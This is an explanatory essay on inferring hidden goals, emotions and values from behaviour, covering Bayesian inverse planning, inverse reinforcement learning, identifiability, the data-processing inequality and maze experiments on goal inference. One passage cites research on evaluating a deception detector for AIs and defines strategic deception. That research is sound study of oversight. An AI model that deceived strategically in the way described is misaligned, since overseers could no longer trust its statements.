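# Inferring hidden goals, emotions and values from observed behaviour

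## What is observed and what must be inferred

People infer what others want, feel and care about from what they do and say. Psychologists study how people do this and how often they are right. Economists and computer scientists have built formal methods for the same task, and researchers have applied such methods to people, animals and AI systems. In all these cases, inference is difficult because different inner states can lead to the same behaviour, and the behaviour alone is often not enough to tell which state produced it.

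Suppose a collection for a children's hospital goes round an office, and one employee puts in a fifty-pound note while her colleagues watch. She may want the hospital to have the money, want her colleagues to think well of her, or hope that a large note will push the others into giving more. She may feel sorry for the children, or just feel awkward at being next in line. Any of these motives would result in the same donation, and she may have several at once.

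Observers of such an act also infer more than one motive. Chapman, Valenzuela and Vohs (2024), in *More than just your name*, asked 313 Americans to imagine that someone called Jordan gave $10 or $100 to a struggling restaurant, either anonymously or under a real name. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much Jordan used the gift to show off and how much to encourage others to donate. Giving under a real name raised the average rating for showing off from 1.55 to 3.62 and for encouraging others from 4.19 to 4.82. Participants therefore treated the use of a real name as evidence of a selfish motive and, more weakly, of a generous one.

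Jordan is invented, so these ratings show only what observers infer. Experiments on real donors give more direct evidence of motives. *Hey Look at Me* describes a field experiment with a Yale service club, in which the promise of public recognition increased giving. It also describes a laboratory experiment designed to separate the wish for a good image from the wish to influence other people's gifts. The evidence favoured the wish for a good image. Chapman and colleagues' participants had instead rated the public donor higher on encouraging others than on showing off. The settings differ too much for one result to refute the other, but observers' impressions of a motive are weak evidence of it, even when many observers agree.

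### Goals, emotions, values and their distance from the action

Everyone in the office saw the action. The states behind it are latent, meaning that an observer does not see them and has to infer them. A goal is an outcome the agent is trying to bring about on a particular occasion, such as a better-funded hospital or an impressed manager. An emotion is a short-lived reaction to how events bear on what the agent wants and expects, such as awkwardness when the tin arrives. A value is a lasting standard of what matters, and it gives rise to the agent's goals. Generosity and social standing are both possible values here. A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Beliefs are latent too, and they also affect what the agent does. If the employee had thought nobody was looking, the same wish to impress might not have led to a donation.

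Depth is the number of causal steps between a latent state and the observed action. In the standard chain, a value leads to a goal and the goal leads to an action, so the goal is at depth one and the value at depth two. The order is clear because values are general and goals are specific to a situation. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind a widely used theory of basic values, writes that values transcend specific actions and situations and serve as standards or criteria. Honesty, in an example from the European Social Survey (2023), may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. A value therefore affects a particular action only through the goal a person has in that situation, and that goal can favour a different action than the value would. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to simulate particular people, gives the example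 of someone who values honesty but still tells a child that Santa Claus is real. A listener who heard only that conversation could identify the speaker's goal and still infer the wrong value.

Many people expect inference to get worse with depth for this sort of reason. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed.

Emotions do not fit on the ladder. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, drew a causal diagram of how ordinary observers think emotions work. In the diagram, the outcome of an event combines with a person's beliefs and desires to produce an emotion, which causes a facial expression and influences the next action. That action leads to a new outcome and then a new emotion. So guilt about last year's collection comes before the donation, and relief comes after it. Depth also depends on which behaviour the observer sees. The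 goal is one step from the donation but two steps from the relieved smile, because the emotion comes between the goal and the smile. Ong and colleagues note that their diagram describes what observers believe, and that emotions may actually work differently.

### Probability and information

Bayes' rule is the standard way to reason from an action back to its cause. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing an action is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the action if the hypothesis is true:

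P(hypothesis | action) = P(action | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(action)

Suppose half of all donors mainly want to impress, and they give publicly 80% of the time. The other half mainly want to help, and they give publicly 40% of the time. A public gift then raises the probability that the donor mainly wants to impress from 50% to about 67%, which is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4).

Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. It is 1 bit when two motives are equally likely and 0 when the motive is certain. After a public gift, the observer's entropy is 0.92 bits. After an anonymous gift, which lowers the probability of the wish to impress to 25%, it is 0.81 bits. Public gifts make up 60% of the total, so the average is about 0.88 bits. The drop from 1 to 0.88 is the mutual information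 between motive and gift, the average amount by which observing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In this example, it is about an eighth of the 1 bit the observer would need to be sure of the motive.

### From wants to behaviour

Bayes' rule needs the probability of an action given a want, and that requires some account of how wants turn into actions. Researchers usually start from the Markov decision process, a simplified description of an agent acting in a world. It consists, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, of these parts:

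- a set of states that the world can be in, with probabilities for the starting state;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the action;
- a reward function R, which gives a number for each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The reward function formally represents what the agent wants. In the office example, it might assign positive numbers to money in the tin and approving looks, and a negative number to losing fifty pounds. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much. The agent's total discounted reward is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

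A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy the planner. All of the agent's skill, bias and confusion belongs to the planner. A perfect planner returns a policy with the highest expected total reward, while the planner of a forgetful or impatient agent returns a worse policy for the same reward function.

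Since people make mistakes, many researchers assume a planner with noise in it. Under Boltzmann rationality the agent chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their worth:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b

Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The number β sets how reliable the agent is. If one option is worth one unit more than the only alternative, the agent picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, which can confuse readers who know the term from physics, where a higher temperature means more noise.)

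An observer with a model of how an agent plans can reason backwards from the agent's actions. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals and beliefs that would have led a planning agent to act as it did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) computes a reward function from observed behaviour.

### Three ways for an inference to fail

The invented donors show that these inferences can go wrong in different ways. One problem is too little data, which more data can help fix. After one public gift, the observer was 67% confident. If the same person gives publicly on three separate occasions, that figure rises to 89%. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated agents. A model must infer the agents' desires, beliefs and destinations from their paths, but the early part of a path fits several explanations.

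If donors who want to help instead also gave publicly 80% of the time, a public gift would be equally likely under both motives, and the observer would still assign each motive a 50% probability after seeing a thousand such gifts. The motive would not be identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. But an observer who could watch the same people when no one else would ever learn of their gifts might separate the two motives quickly.

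Failures of this type vary in degree. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) formalises this for reward functions. It treats a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. The model determines the reward up to a set of transformations if two reward functions yield the same policy exactly when a transformation in the set turns one into the other. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that doubling every reward leaves the order of preferences unchanged.

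The third failure is misspecification, an error in the observer's model of how wants lead to behaviour. Suppose donors who want to help still make 80% of their gifts in public, but the observer still believes the figure is 40%. The observer watches a woman who gives in order to help, sees that eight of her ten gifts are public, and concludes with 97% confidence that she wants to impress. Further gifts will tend to increase that confidence. This failure is worse than the other two in one practical respect, because the observer cannot detect it from their own probabilities.

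Trying to avoid the second failure can cause the third. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer who knows neither the planner nor the reward function cannot recover the reward from behaviour alone, even after seeing the agent in many environments, so the observer has to assume a planner. Skalse and Abate think it is unrealistic to expect a behavioural model of people with no misspecification, so they ask how much error an inference can tolerate.

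*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) takes a more hopeful view. It presents a Bayesian model of how people weigh their own interests against those of others, and concludes that an observer can infer in fine detail which values produced a choice and reliably estimate how uncertain that inference is. This may well be right for motives that the model can express. But the misinformed observer above also had precise probabilities, and they were only as good as the figures used to calculate them.

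### Speech is behaviour too

If we ask the employee why she gave, her answer is useful evidence, but it is also an action she chooses for its effects on whoever is listening. If she gave to impress her colleagues, she has the same reason to tell them that she gave for the children. Listeners seem to know this. Chapman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which mentioning a gift made the donor seem more altruistic to people who had not heard of it, but less altruistic to people who already knew.

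Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied what observers make of "Split or Steal", a contest on a British game show. Two players each secretly choose to share a pot of money or take it all, and if both try to take it, both get nothing. Real players chose to split about half of the time. The players talk before choosing, and in the paper's example both vehemently promise to split. A player who means to steal has at least as much reason to make that promise as one who means to split. The promise is about equally likely under either intention, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly change an observer's estimate of what the player intends.

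Statements can also be sincere but wrong. The employee may believe that she gave out of pity when she would have passed the tin along without giving if no one had been watching. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes simple error from strategic deception, which it defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. Either may produce exactly the same false sentence.

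Speech is still often the easiest evidence to obtain. A stranger who asks the way to the station has revealed a goal that an observer might otherwise need to follow them for ten minutes to work out. Wordless behaviour, like speech, can be affected by an audience, so an observer's presence can change the evidence. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 117 papers and found that people behave slightly more generously and helpfully when others can observe them, with a correlation of 0.14.

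### Scoring an inference without an answer key

It is hard to tell whether an inference about a latent state is correct, because checking it requires ground truth, an independent record of that state, and for most latent states nobody has one. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. To label the episode as deception, a researcher must already know something about the dog's beliefs and goals, but the label was supposed to help test inferences about those same beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical, which helps but still requires an inference from behaviour.

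Researchers can check inferences about hidden states by building agents whose states they already know. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* can report whether its model recovered beliefs and desires because the simulator supplied the true ones, but the paper acknowledges that this does not show that they can be identified from behaviour alone. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) similarly scores inferences about language-model agents against 36 behavioural profiles. These checks cover only states that the designers thought of, in agents simpler than people.

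With real people, researchers use substitutes for the hidden state itself. Wu and colleagues have a language model judge whether an inferred emotion or value is consistent with what the person wrote, which again compares an inference with behaviour. Houlihan and colleagues test how closely their model matches human observers and say that they do not test whether either is accurate. Personality researchers often use self-other agreement, the correlation between a person's self-rating and an acquaintance's rating of them. The self-rating has all the weaknesses of other speech, and the acquaintance may have formed an opinion partly from what the person said.

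## A stranger who stops to help: why distance from action loses information

A cyclist falls on a busy street, and a passer-by stops. An observer may want to infer the passer-by's goal (whether she means to help the cyclist) or her values (what she cares about in general). Her stopping is evidence about both, but it is much better evidence about her goal. An invented example with exact probabilities shows how much better and why.

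Suppose half of all passers-by are altruists, who value the welfare of others, and half are reputation-seekers, who value being well thought of. An altruist has the goal of helping this particular cyclist with probability 0.9, since she sometimes has an urgent errand of her own. A reputation-seeker has that goal with probability 0.6, because many people on the street would see her help. A person with the goal stops with probability 0.9, since somebody else occasionally gets there first. A person without it stops with probability 0.1, perhaps just to look.

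The probability that a random passer-by has the goal is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75. She may stop with the goal (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or without it (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), so the probability of a stop is 0.70. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the goal once she has stopped:

P(goal | stop) = 0.675 / 0.70 ≈ 0.96

For the value, the observer needs to know how often each kind of person stops. An altruist stops with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a reputation-seeker with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The two kinds are equally common, so:

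P(altruist | stop) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.58) ≈ 0.59

| Probability that she | Before | After she stops | After she walks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| has the goal of helping | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| is an altruist | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The action gives the observer 0.41 of the 0.81 bits they were missing about the goal, or about half, but only 0.05 of the 1 bit they were missing about the value.

Most of this loss happens between the value and the goal. An observer who knew the passer-by's goal without error would put the probability that the passer-by is an altruist at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60, barely above the 0.59 inferred from the stop alone. On a busy street, both kinds of people usually want to help, so knowing that someone wants to help does little to tell them apart.

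The gap looks smaller if we count correct guesses instead of bits. An observer who always picks the likelier answer guesses the goal correctly 75% of the time before seeing what the passer-by does and 90% of the time afterwards. For the value, the figures are 50% and 62%. No method of guessing the value could do much better than 62%. Fano's inequality, which Yao Xie covers in lecture slides on information theory, links the rate of wrong guesses to the remaining uncertainty. With 0.95 bits of uncertainty left about a two-way question, any method will be wrong at least about 37% of the time.

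### Information along a chain

The value comes out behind the goal in this example for a general reason. Value, goal and action form a Markov chain, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines by the way the joint probability splits into factors:

p(value, goal, action) = p(value) × p(goal | value) × p(action | goal)

The last factor does not contain the value. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that in any chain of this shape, the first variable gives no further information about the last once we know the middle one. If we already know that the passer-by wants to help, learning that she is an altruist does not improve our prediction of whether she will stop.

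In every such chain, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(value; action) ≤ I(goal; action)

Here I is mutual information. The proof is short, and *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a version of it that builds on a textbook by Cover and Thomas. It starts from the information that the action carries about the value and the goal together. We can add this up by starting with the goal or by starting with the value, and the total must be the same:

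I(goal; action) + I(value; action | goal) = I(value; action) + I(goal; action | value)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". The second term on the left is zero, because the value adds nothing once we know the goal. The last term on the right is a mutual information, so it cannot be negative. The action therefore carries at least as much information about the goal as about the value. In the street example, the equation is 0.41 + 0 = 0.05 + 0.36, where 0.36 bits is the information we would gain about the goal from the stop if we already knew the passer-by's value.

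*Quantum Information Theory and Applications to Quantum Cryptography* compares the chain from value to goal to action to a pipeline, where any information the far end shares with the start must also be shared with the middle. The action also cannot carry more information about the value than the goal does, which in the street is just 0.09 bits. Later analysis of the stop cannot recover information lost at either step.

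This is good theoretical support for the view that inference gets worse with depth, but it assumes that the value affects the action only through the goal. Habit could break that assumption. Suppose altruists always stop when someone falls, whatever their goal that day, and reputation-seekers never do. A stop would then carry the full 1 bit about the value but only 0.09 bits about the goal. The more distant state would be easier to infer, and the inequality would not apply, because the value would affect the action directly.

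Even where the assumption holds, the inequality compares only how many bits the same observations carry about each state. It does not compare what an observer can learn about a value in a year with what they can learn about a goal in a minute, or account for how many bits it takes to answer each question.

### Values last longer than goals

Suppose the observer sees the same woman in 20 public situations of this kind, and she stops in 16 of them. Each stop multiplies the odds that she is an altruist by 0.82/0.58, and each failure to stop multiplies them by 0.18/0.42. The odds are then about 8.6 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Over many such people, an observer who sees 20 occasions for each person names the right value about 89% of the time, almost as often as an observer who sees a single occasion names the right goal (90%).

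Repetition helps here because the woman has the same value on all 20 occasions but a new goal on each, so every stop or failure to stop is evidence about the value. In general, more data means more information, as course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare put it, in the sense that two observations together never carry less information about an unknown than one of them does alone. With enough occasions, the observer can become as sure of the value as they like, but the goal on a particular day may always remain uncertain. If a known altruist walks past, the chance that she wanted to help is 0.09 / 0.18, or one half, and watching her on other days will not change that.

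The data-processing inequality still holds for the whole series. The 20 actions carry at least as much information about the 20 goals together as about the one value, but there are 20 goals to learn and only one value.

The calculation also assumes that the occasions are independent once the value is fixed. If the woman was walking with her manager each time, or all 20 occasions fell in one unusually cheerful week, they count for less than 20 independent occasions would. If they were in effect copies of a single occasion, the observer's probability should still be 0.59.

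Cognitive scientists call a related effect the blessing of abstraction. In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) simulated an ideal Bayesian learner that had to work out both how four variables influence one another in each of 50 systems and which general laws of causation hold across all of them. One such law is that some variables have no causes inside the system. The learner considered 691 candidate theories of these laws and 543 candidate structures for each system. In most runs it found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the systems. By about 60 observations per system, it did as well as a learner given the correct theory from the start.

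General laws had an advantage because every system supplied evidence about them, while evidence about each structure came only from its own system. When Goodman and colleagues kept the total evidence the same but drew it from only five systems, learning was very slow. A person's value corresponds to the general law, and the separate occasions correspond to the systems. In both settings, what the learner knows in general also helps with the next particular case. After seeing the woman stop 16 times in 20, the observer assigns a probability of 0.87 to her having the goal of helping on the next occasion, compared with 0.75 for a stranger.

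The simulated learner had favourable conditions. The true theory was always among those it could consider, and visible features marked some variables as having no causes inside the system. Without these features, learning was extremely slow.

The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman points out a limit to the blessing of abstraction. Data are more informative about the lower levels of a hierarchy because less randomness separates those levels from the data. This is the same loss of information along the chain described earlier. People can learn the abstract level quickly despite this loss only if the specific cases cluster closely around it. In an experiment, Gershman produced both fast and slow learning of the abstract level by varying how widely the specific cases were spread.

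Suppose that, in the street example, goals followed values more loosely, so that altruists had the goal of helping with probability 0.78 and reputation-seekers with probability 0.72. The difference between their rates of stopping would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 5. The number of occasions an observer needs rises roughly with the inverse square of that difference, so reaching the same confidence would take about 500 occasions instead of 20, and few people observe even a friend in that many comparable situations.

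### What averaging does for personality

Personality researchers met the same problem in real behaviour. From the 1920s on, psychologists found surprisingly little consistency in how people ranked relative to one another across situations, which challenged the idea of a trait, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way. Seymour Epstein responded by no longer relying on single acts. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports that in 1979 he showed that measurements in several areas of behaviour become more reliable as researchers combine more occasions. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, from a personality textbook, explains that a person is sometimes a little more assertive than usual and sometimes a little less, and that these variations tend to cancel out over many occasions.

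In a mixed crowd of altruists and reputation-seekers, the correlation between whether someone stops to help on one occasion and whether they stop on another is only 0.07. The correlation between each person's average over 20 public occasions and their average over another 20 is 0.60. The people are the same in both comparisons, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.07 that they have no lasting values.

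Data from daily life fit this pattern. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which one person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people differed from each other, yet the person's standing on a trait predicted their average behaviour. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found that between 31% and 55% of the variation in trait-related behaviours was between people, and the rest was within the same person over time. By contrast, people's average trait-related experiences, such as feeling outgoing or open, correlated at 0.93 or more from one week to the next for several traits.

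However, a person's average behaviour can be stable without accurately reflecting their values. People tend to return to the same places and the same company, so the average may be stable because their situations are. A woman who walks down the same crowded street every day could stop to help very regularly because of the crowd. Averaging removes the noise from her behaviour, but it does not show whether the remaining pattern comes from her values or her surroundings.

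### Situations that separate two values

The observer could learn faster by choosing a better situation. Suppose the cyclist falls on an empty lane, where a reputation-seeker has the goal of helping with probability only 0.2, while the altruist's probability is still 0.9. The reputation-seeker now stops 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time, and one stop gives:

P(altruist | private stop) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.26) ≈ 0.76

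One stop in private, on the lane, is stronger evidence about the value than three in public, on the street. On average, observing what someone does on the lane provides 0.24 bits of information about the value, nearly five times as much as on the street.

The audience matters because it is a second possible cause of the goal. Ambuehl and colleagues describe explaining away, a common pattern in causal reasoning in which people give less weight to other causes once they learn of one plausible cause. The audience on the busy street is a plausible cause of the wish to help, which makes the wish weaker evidence of altruism there than on the lane, where there is no audience.

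Adding up occasions can therefore lose information as well as gather it. Suppose an observer watches two women on ten public and ten private occasions each, and each woman stops 13 times in all. One stops on all ten public occasions and three private ones, the other on six public occasions and seven private ones. The first woman is an altruist with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.92, but an observer who kept only the totals could not tell them apart. Epstein similarly warned, in a follow-up to his work on averaging, that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and reduce both reliability and validity. He still judged single items of behaviour too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait.

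Situations that distinguish between two values are hard to use in practice, because the observer has to know in advance where the values would lead to different goals, and has to watch without being noticed. If the woman on the empty lane notices someone behind a hedge, she knows she can be seen, just as she would in public.

### Coarse questions need fewer bits

A value can also be easier to infer than a goal because there are fewer possible answers. Suppose a supermarket sells ten ready meals, five of them in a vegetarian aisle. Half of the shoppers have a lasting commitment not to eat animals, and each wants one of the five vegetarian meals. Each of the others wants one of the five meat dishes. All ten meals are equally popular.

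When a shopper walks into the vegetarian aisle, the observer learns the shopper's value for certain, which is 1 bit of information. Identifying which of the ten meals the shopper wants takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The choice of aisle provides 1 of those bits and leaves five meals equally likely, so a guess at the goal would be right only one time in five.

The data-processing inequality holds with equality here, because the aisle gives the observer 1 bit about the value and 1 bit about the meal. That bit fully determines the two-way value but is less than a third of the information needed to identify one of ten meals. The observer therefore loses no information from the value's greater depth, and the meal, though shallower, remains unclear.

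The example relies on a perfect link between value and goal. If meat-eaters went into the vegetarian aisle 30% of the time, because some of them like lentil curry, a shopper found there would be a vegetarian with probability 1 / 1.3, or about 0.77. The example also relies on a coarse description of the value. People may avoid meat for the sake of animals, their health, the climate or their religion. If these four reasons are equally common and lead to the same choices among the five meals, an observer who is certain that a shopper is a vegetarian still lacks 2 bits of information about why. People who disagree about how easy values are to read may have different levels of detail in mind. The level of detail also affects scores in research. In work with simulated agents, for example, researchers have measured a gap between how well observers recover motives and how well they recover value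 systems.

### Values that never come apart

Repetition, telling situations and coarse questions all depend on some observed difference in behaviour. Suppose one woman values the welfare of others, and another values the approval of God, who she believes sees everything she does. Each has the goal of helping with probability 0.9 on both the busy street and the empty lane, and each stops 82% of the time. The observer's probability for each value therefore stays at 0.50 however many occasions they see. The value is not identifiable, like the motive of the invented donors when both kinds gave publicly equally often.

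The empty lane does not help, because the second woman does not see it as empty. Averaging gives a very precise estimate of 82% for both women. Their actions carry 0 bits of information about which of these two values a woman holds, though each action carries information about her goal on that occasion.

For some purposes, the observer can treat both women as people who help whether or not other people are watching. This description predicts their behaviour in every situation seen so far as well as any finer one would, but it could fail if the second woman lost her faith.

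## Goals inferred from movement in small mazes

The easiest goals to infer are probably places that someone is walking to. Such a goal directly causes the movement, and each step can add evidence about it. Psychologists study these inferences with animations in which a dot moves through a simple maze towards one of a few marked squares. Inverse planning predicts very well what people infer from these animations, but that doesn't show that their inferences would be correct about a real mind.

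### Inverse planning step by step

Suppose a dot stands on an open floor and can move one square north, south, east or west. It has two possible goals. Exit A is three squares east and three north of the dot, and exit B is three squares east and three south. An observer who wants to know where the dot is going can proceed as follows:

1. List the possible goals and give each a starting probability, here 0.50.
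2. For each goal, work out the total cost of each available move, including the shortest route to the goal afterwards.
3. Turn these costs into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.
4. Update the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule after every move.

If each move costs 1, a dot heading for A can reach it at a total cost of 6 by starting east or north. Starting south or west raises the total to 8, because the dot has to make up the lost ground. At β = 1, the dot goes east or north with probability 0.44 each, and south or west with probability 0.06 each. For a dot heading for B, north and south swap places. Now suppose the dot moves east once and then north twice:

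| Move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The move east doesn't change the odds, because it is equally good for both goals. Each move north multiplies the odds on A by about 7.4. If the observer assumed the agent was less reliable, with β = 0.5, the probability of A after the same path would be only 0.88.

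Suppose the dot then moves south twice. If the observer assumes that the goal never changes, these moves cancel the two moves north and the probability of A returns to 0.50. If the observer allows a 10% chance that the goal switches after each move, the probability of A is 0.11. The probability of A therefore depends on what kinds of goal the observer thinks the agent can have, as well as on the path.

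### What people infer in mazes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked which kinds of goal people have in mind when they watch such a dot. They compared four models with people's judgements:

- In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it gets there, and any detour is noise.
- In the changing-goals model, the agent may switch to another goal after any move.
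- In the subgoal model, the agent may want to pass through some other square on the way.
- The motion heuristic ignores most of the path and assumes that the goal is probably whatever the agent last moved towards.

In one experiment, 16 people watched dots move through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with three possible goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point.

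| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These are correlations between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings. The researchers tuned β and the other parameters on some of the ratings and tested each model on others.

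The motion heuristic did almost as well as the best model on current goals, because most paths led so clearly towards one goal that all the models gave similar answers. It failed when the evidence came from earlier in the path. In some mazes, a wall with a gap in it stood between the dot and goals A and B. Some dots went round the wall when the gap would have been a shorter way to B. Even when such a dot's latest moves were equally good for A and B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely, because a dot heading for B should have used the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equal. When the wall had no gap, going round it was the best way to both goals, so participants had no reason to prefer A.

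Walls can also change how people interpret one agent's movement relative to another. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, showed 20 people pairs of dots and asked whether each dot was approaching or avoiding the other. When a red dot moved towards a green one and ignored an exit behind it, people mostly thought it was approaching. When the researchers removed the exit, people became unsure, because a red dot trying to escape might now have to go past the green one. A model based only on the direction of movement could not predict this change.

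The experiment on future routes involved a harder problem, because an observer can explain any path perfectly by adding a subgoal at every turn. Even unlimited data would fit an endless number of goals. Bayes' rule limits this if the observer gives complicated goals a lower starting probability. A subgoal is then worth adding only if it explains a large detour, or the same detour on several occasions. Participants reasoned in much this way. They expected an alien to pass through a square again if it had gone out of its way to reach that square from several starting points, but they expected this less strongly if a wall explained the route. The preference for simple goals comes from the observer, so an agent with complicated goals could still mislead them.

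### When the agent may be mistaken

The dots in these mazes were assumed to know where everything was. Real agents often do not, so a detour can come from a different desire or a false belief. Someone who walks past the nearest café to another one may prefer the second, or may wrongly think the nearest is closed.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people handle this problem. In their main example, a hungry student can buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck, but the campus has only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants inferred that he liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind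 the building, even though that truck was not on campus.

The inferences about the student's favourite truck and his beliefs depend on each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each truck is equally likely to be his favourite, and he is equally likely to believe that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He walks round the building with probability 0.9 if he believes his favourite is there, and 0.1 otherwise. After finding the Lebanese truck, he returns to the Korean one with probability 0.9 if Korean is his favourite, 0.1 if Lebanese is, and 0.5 if Mexican is. If an observer sees him walk round the building and then return to the Korean truck, the probability that Mexican is his favourite is 0.59, as is the probability that he expected the Mexican truck. If the observer then learns that he had expected the Lebanese truck, the probability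 that Mexican is his favourite falls to 0.22.

The model that Baker and colleagues tested does this calculation for whole paths. It infers how much the agent wants each truck and what he believed at the start, and it updates his beliefs as new places come into view. The researchers compared it with the ratings of 16 people in 73 scenarios, and also tested three simpler models:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
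|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model fit participants' ratings of beliefs less well than their ratings of desires. Belief ratings changed with small details of the layout, while desire ratings depended almost entirely on which of seven broad types a scenario belonged to, such as going to look behind the building and then coming back. Within a type, the full model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to participants' desire ratings.

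The gap between the correlations of 0.91 and 0.78 is weak evidence that deeper states are harder to infer. In the model, beliefs and desires feed into the same plan, so neither is clearly deeper. The correlations also do not measure whether anyone inferred correctly.

Simple motion cues predicted people's ratings of beliefs as well as the full model did. However, the researchers had fitted the weights on these cues to people's ratings, and the predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside each. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for lunch and inferred where three food carts were. Predictions from motion cues had a correlation of only 0.61 with people's inferences, compared with 0.91 for the full model.

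Ignoring beliefs also affects what an observer infers about desires. The model in which the agent always knows where the trucks are could not explain why anyone would walk towards an absent truck, so its fit for desires fell to 0.72. This is an example of misspecification, in which a wrong assumption about what the agent knows leads to errors in the inferred desires.

The student's disappointed face on seeing the Lebanese truck would help separate the two, and so would his habits. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* uses the habits of simulated pedestrians. If a pedestrian often went to a place but has recently stopped, the model can treat the change as a sign that the pedestrian believes the place is closed. This works in the simulation because each pedestrian's preferences stay fixed. A real person may have stopped going to a café because they got tired of the food,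 and their path would look the same.

### Agreement with observers and accuracy

Like Houlihan and colleagues' game-show study, these experiments measure how closely a model agrees with human observers, not whether the observers are right. In the first maze experiment, the researchers chose a goal for each path they designed but scored their models against people's ratings of the goals.

If people and a model share the same mistaken assumption, they will agree closely and both be wrong. A model that matches the mean rating of 16 people may also match few of them individually, and its correlation with the mean does not show how much those people disagreed with each other.

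More recent work often uses the same kind of score. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes a model of how people infer goals from physical actions. Participants saw an initial arrangement and an agent's action on it, then chose which of two final arrangements the agent was trying to produce. In other trials, they saw the initial and final arrangements and chose the action. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.88, which is again a result about observers' judgments.

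Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when they move through space to get food, because humans and their ancestors have faced this problem for so long. If so, observers who expect efficient movement in mazes would be roughly correct. The researchers also warn that observers may expect the same efficiency in settings where people plan poorly. In those settings, someone who makes the same mistake every time would be easy to misread.

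### Larger maps and language models

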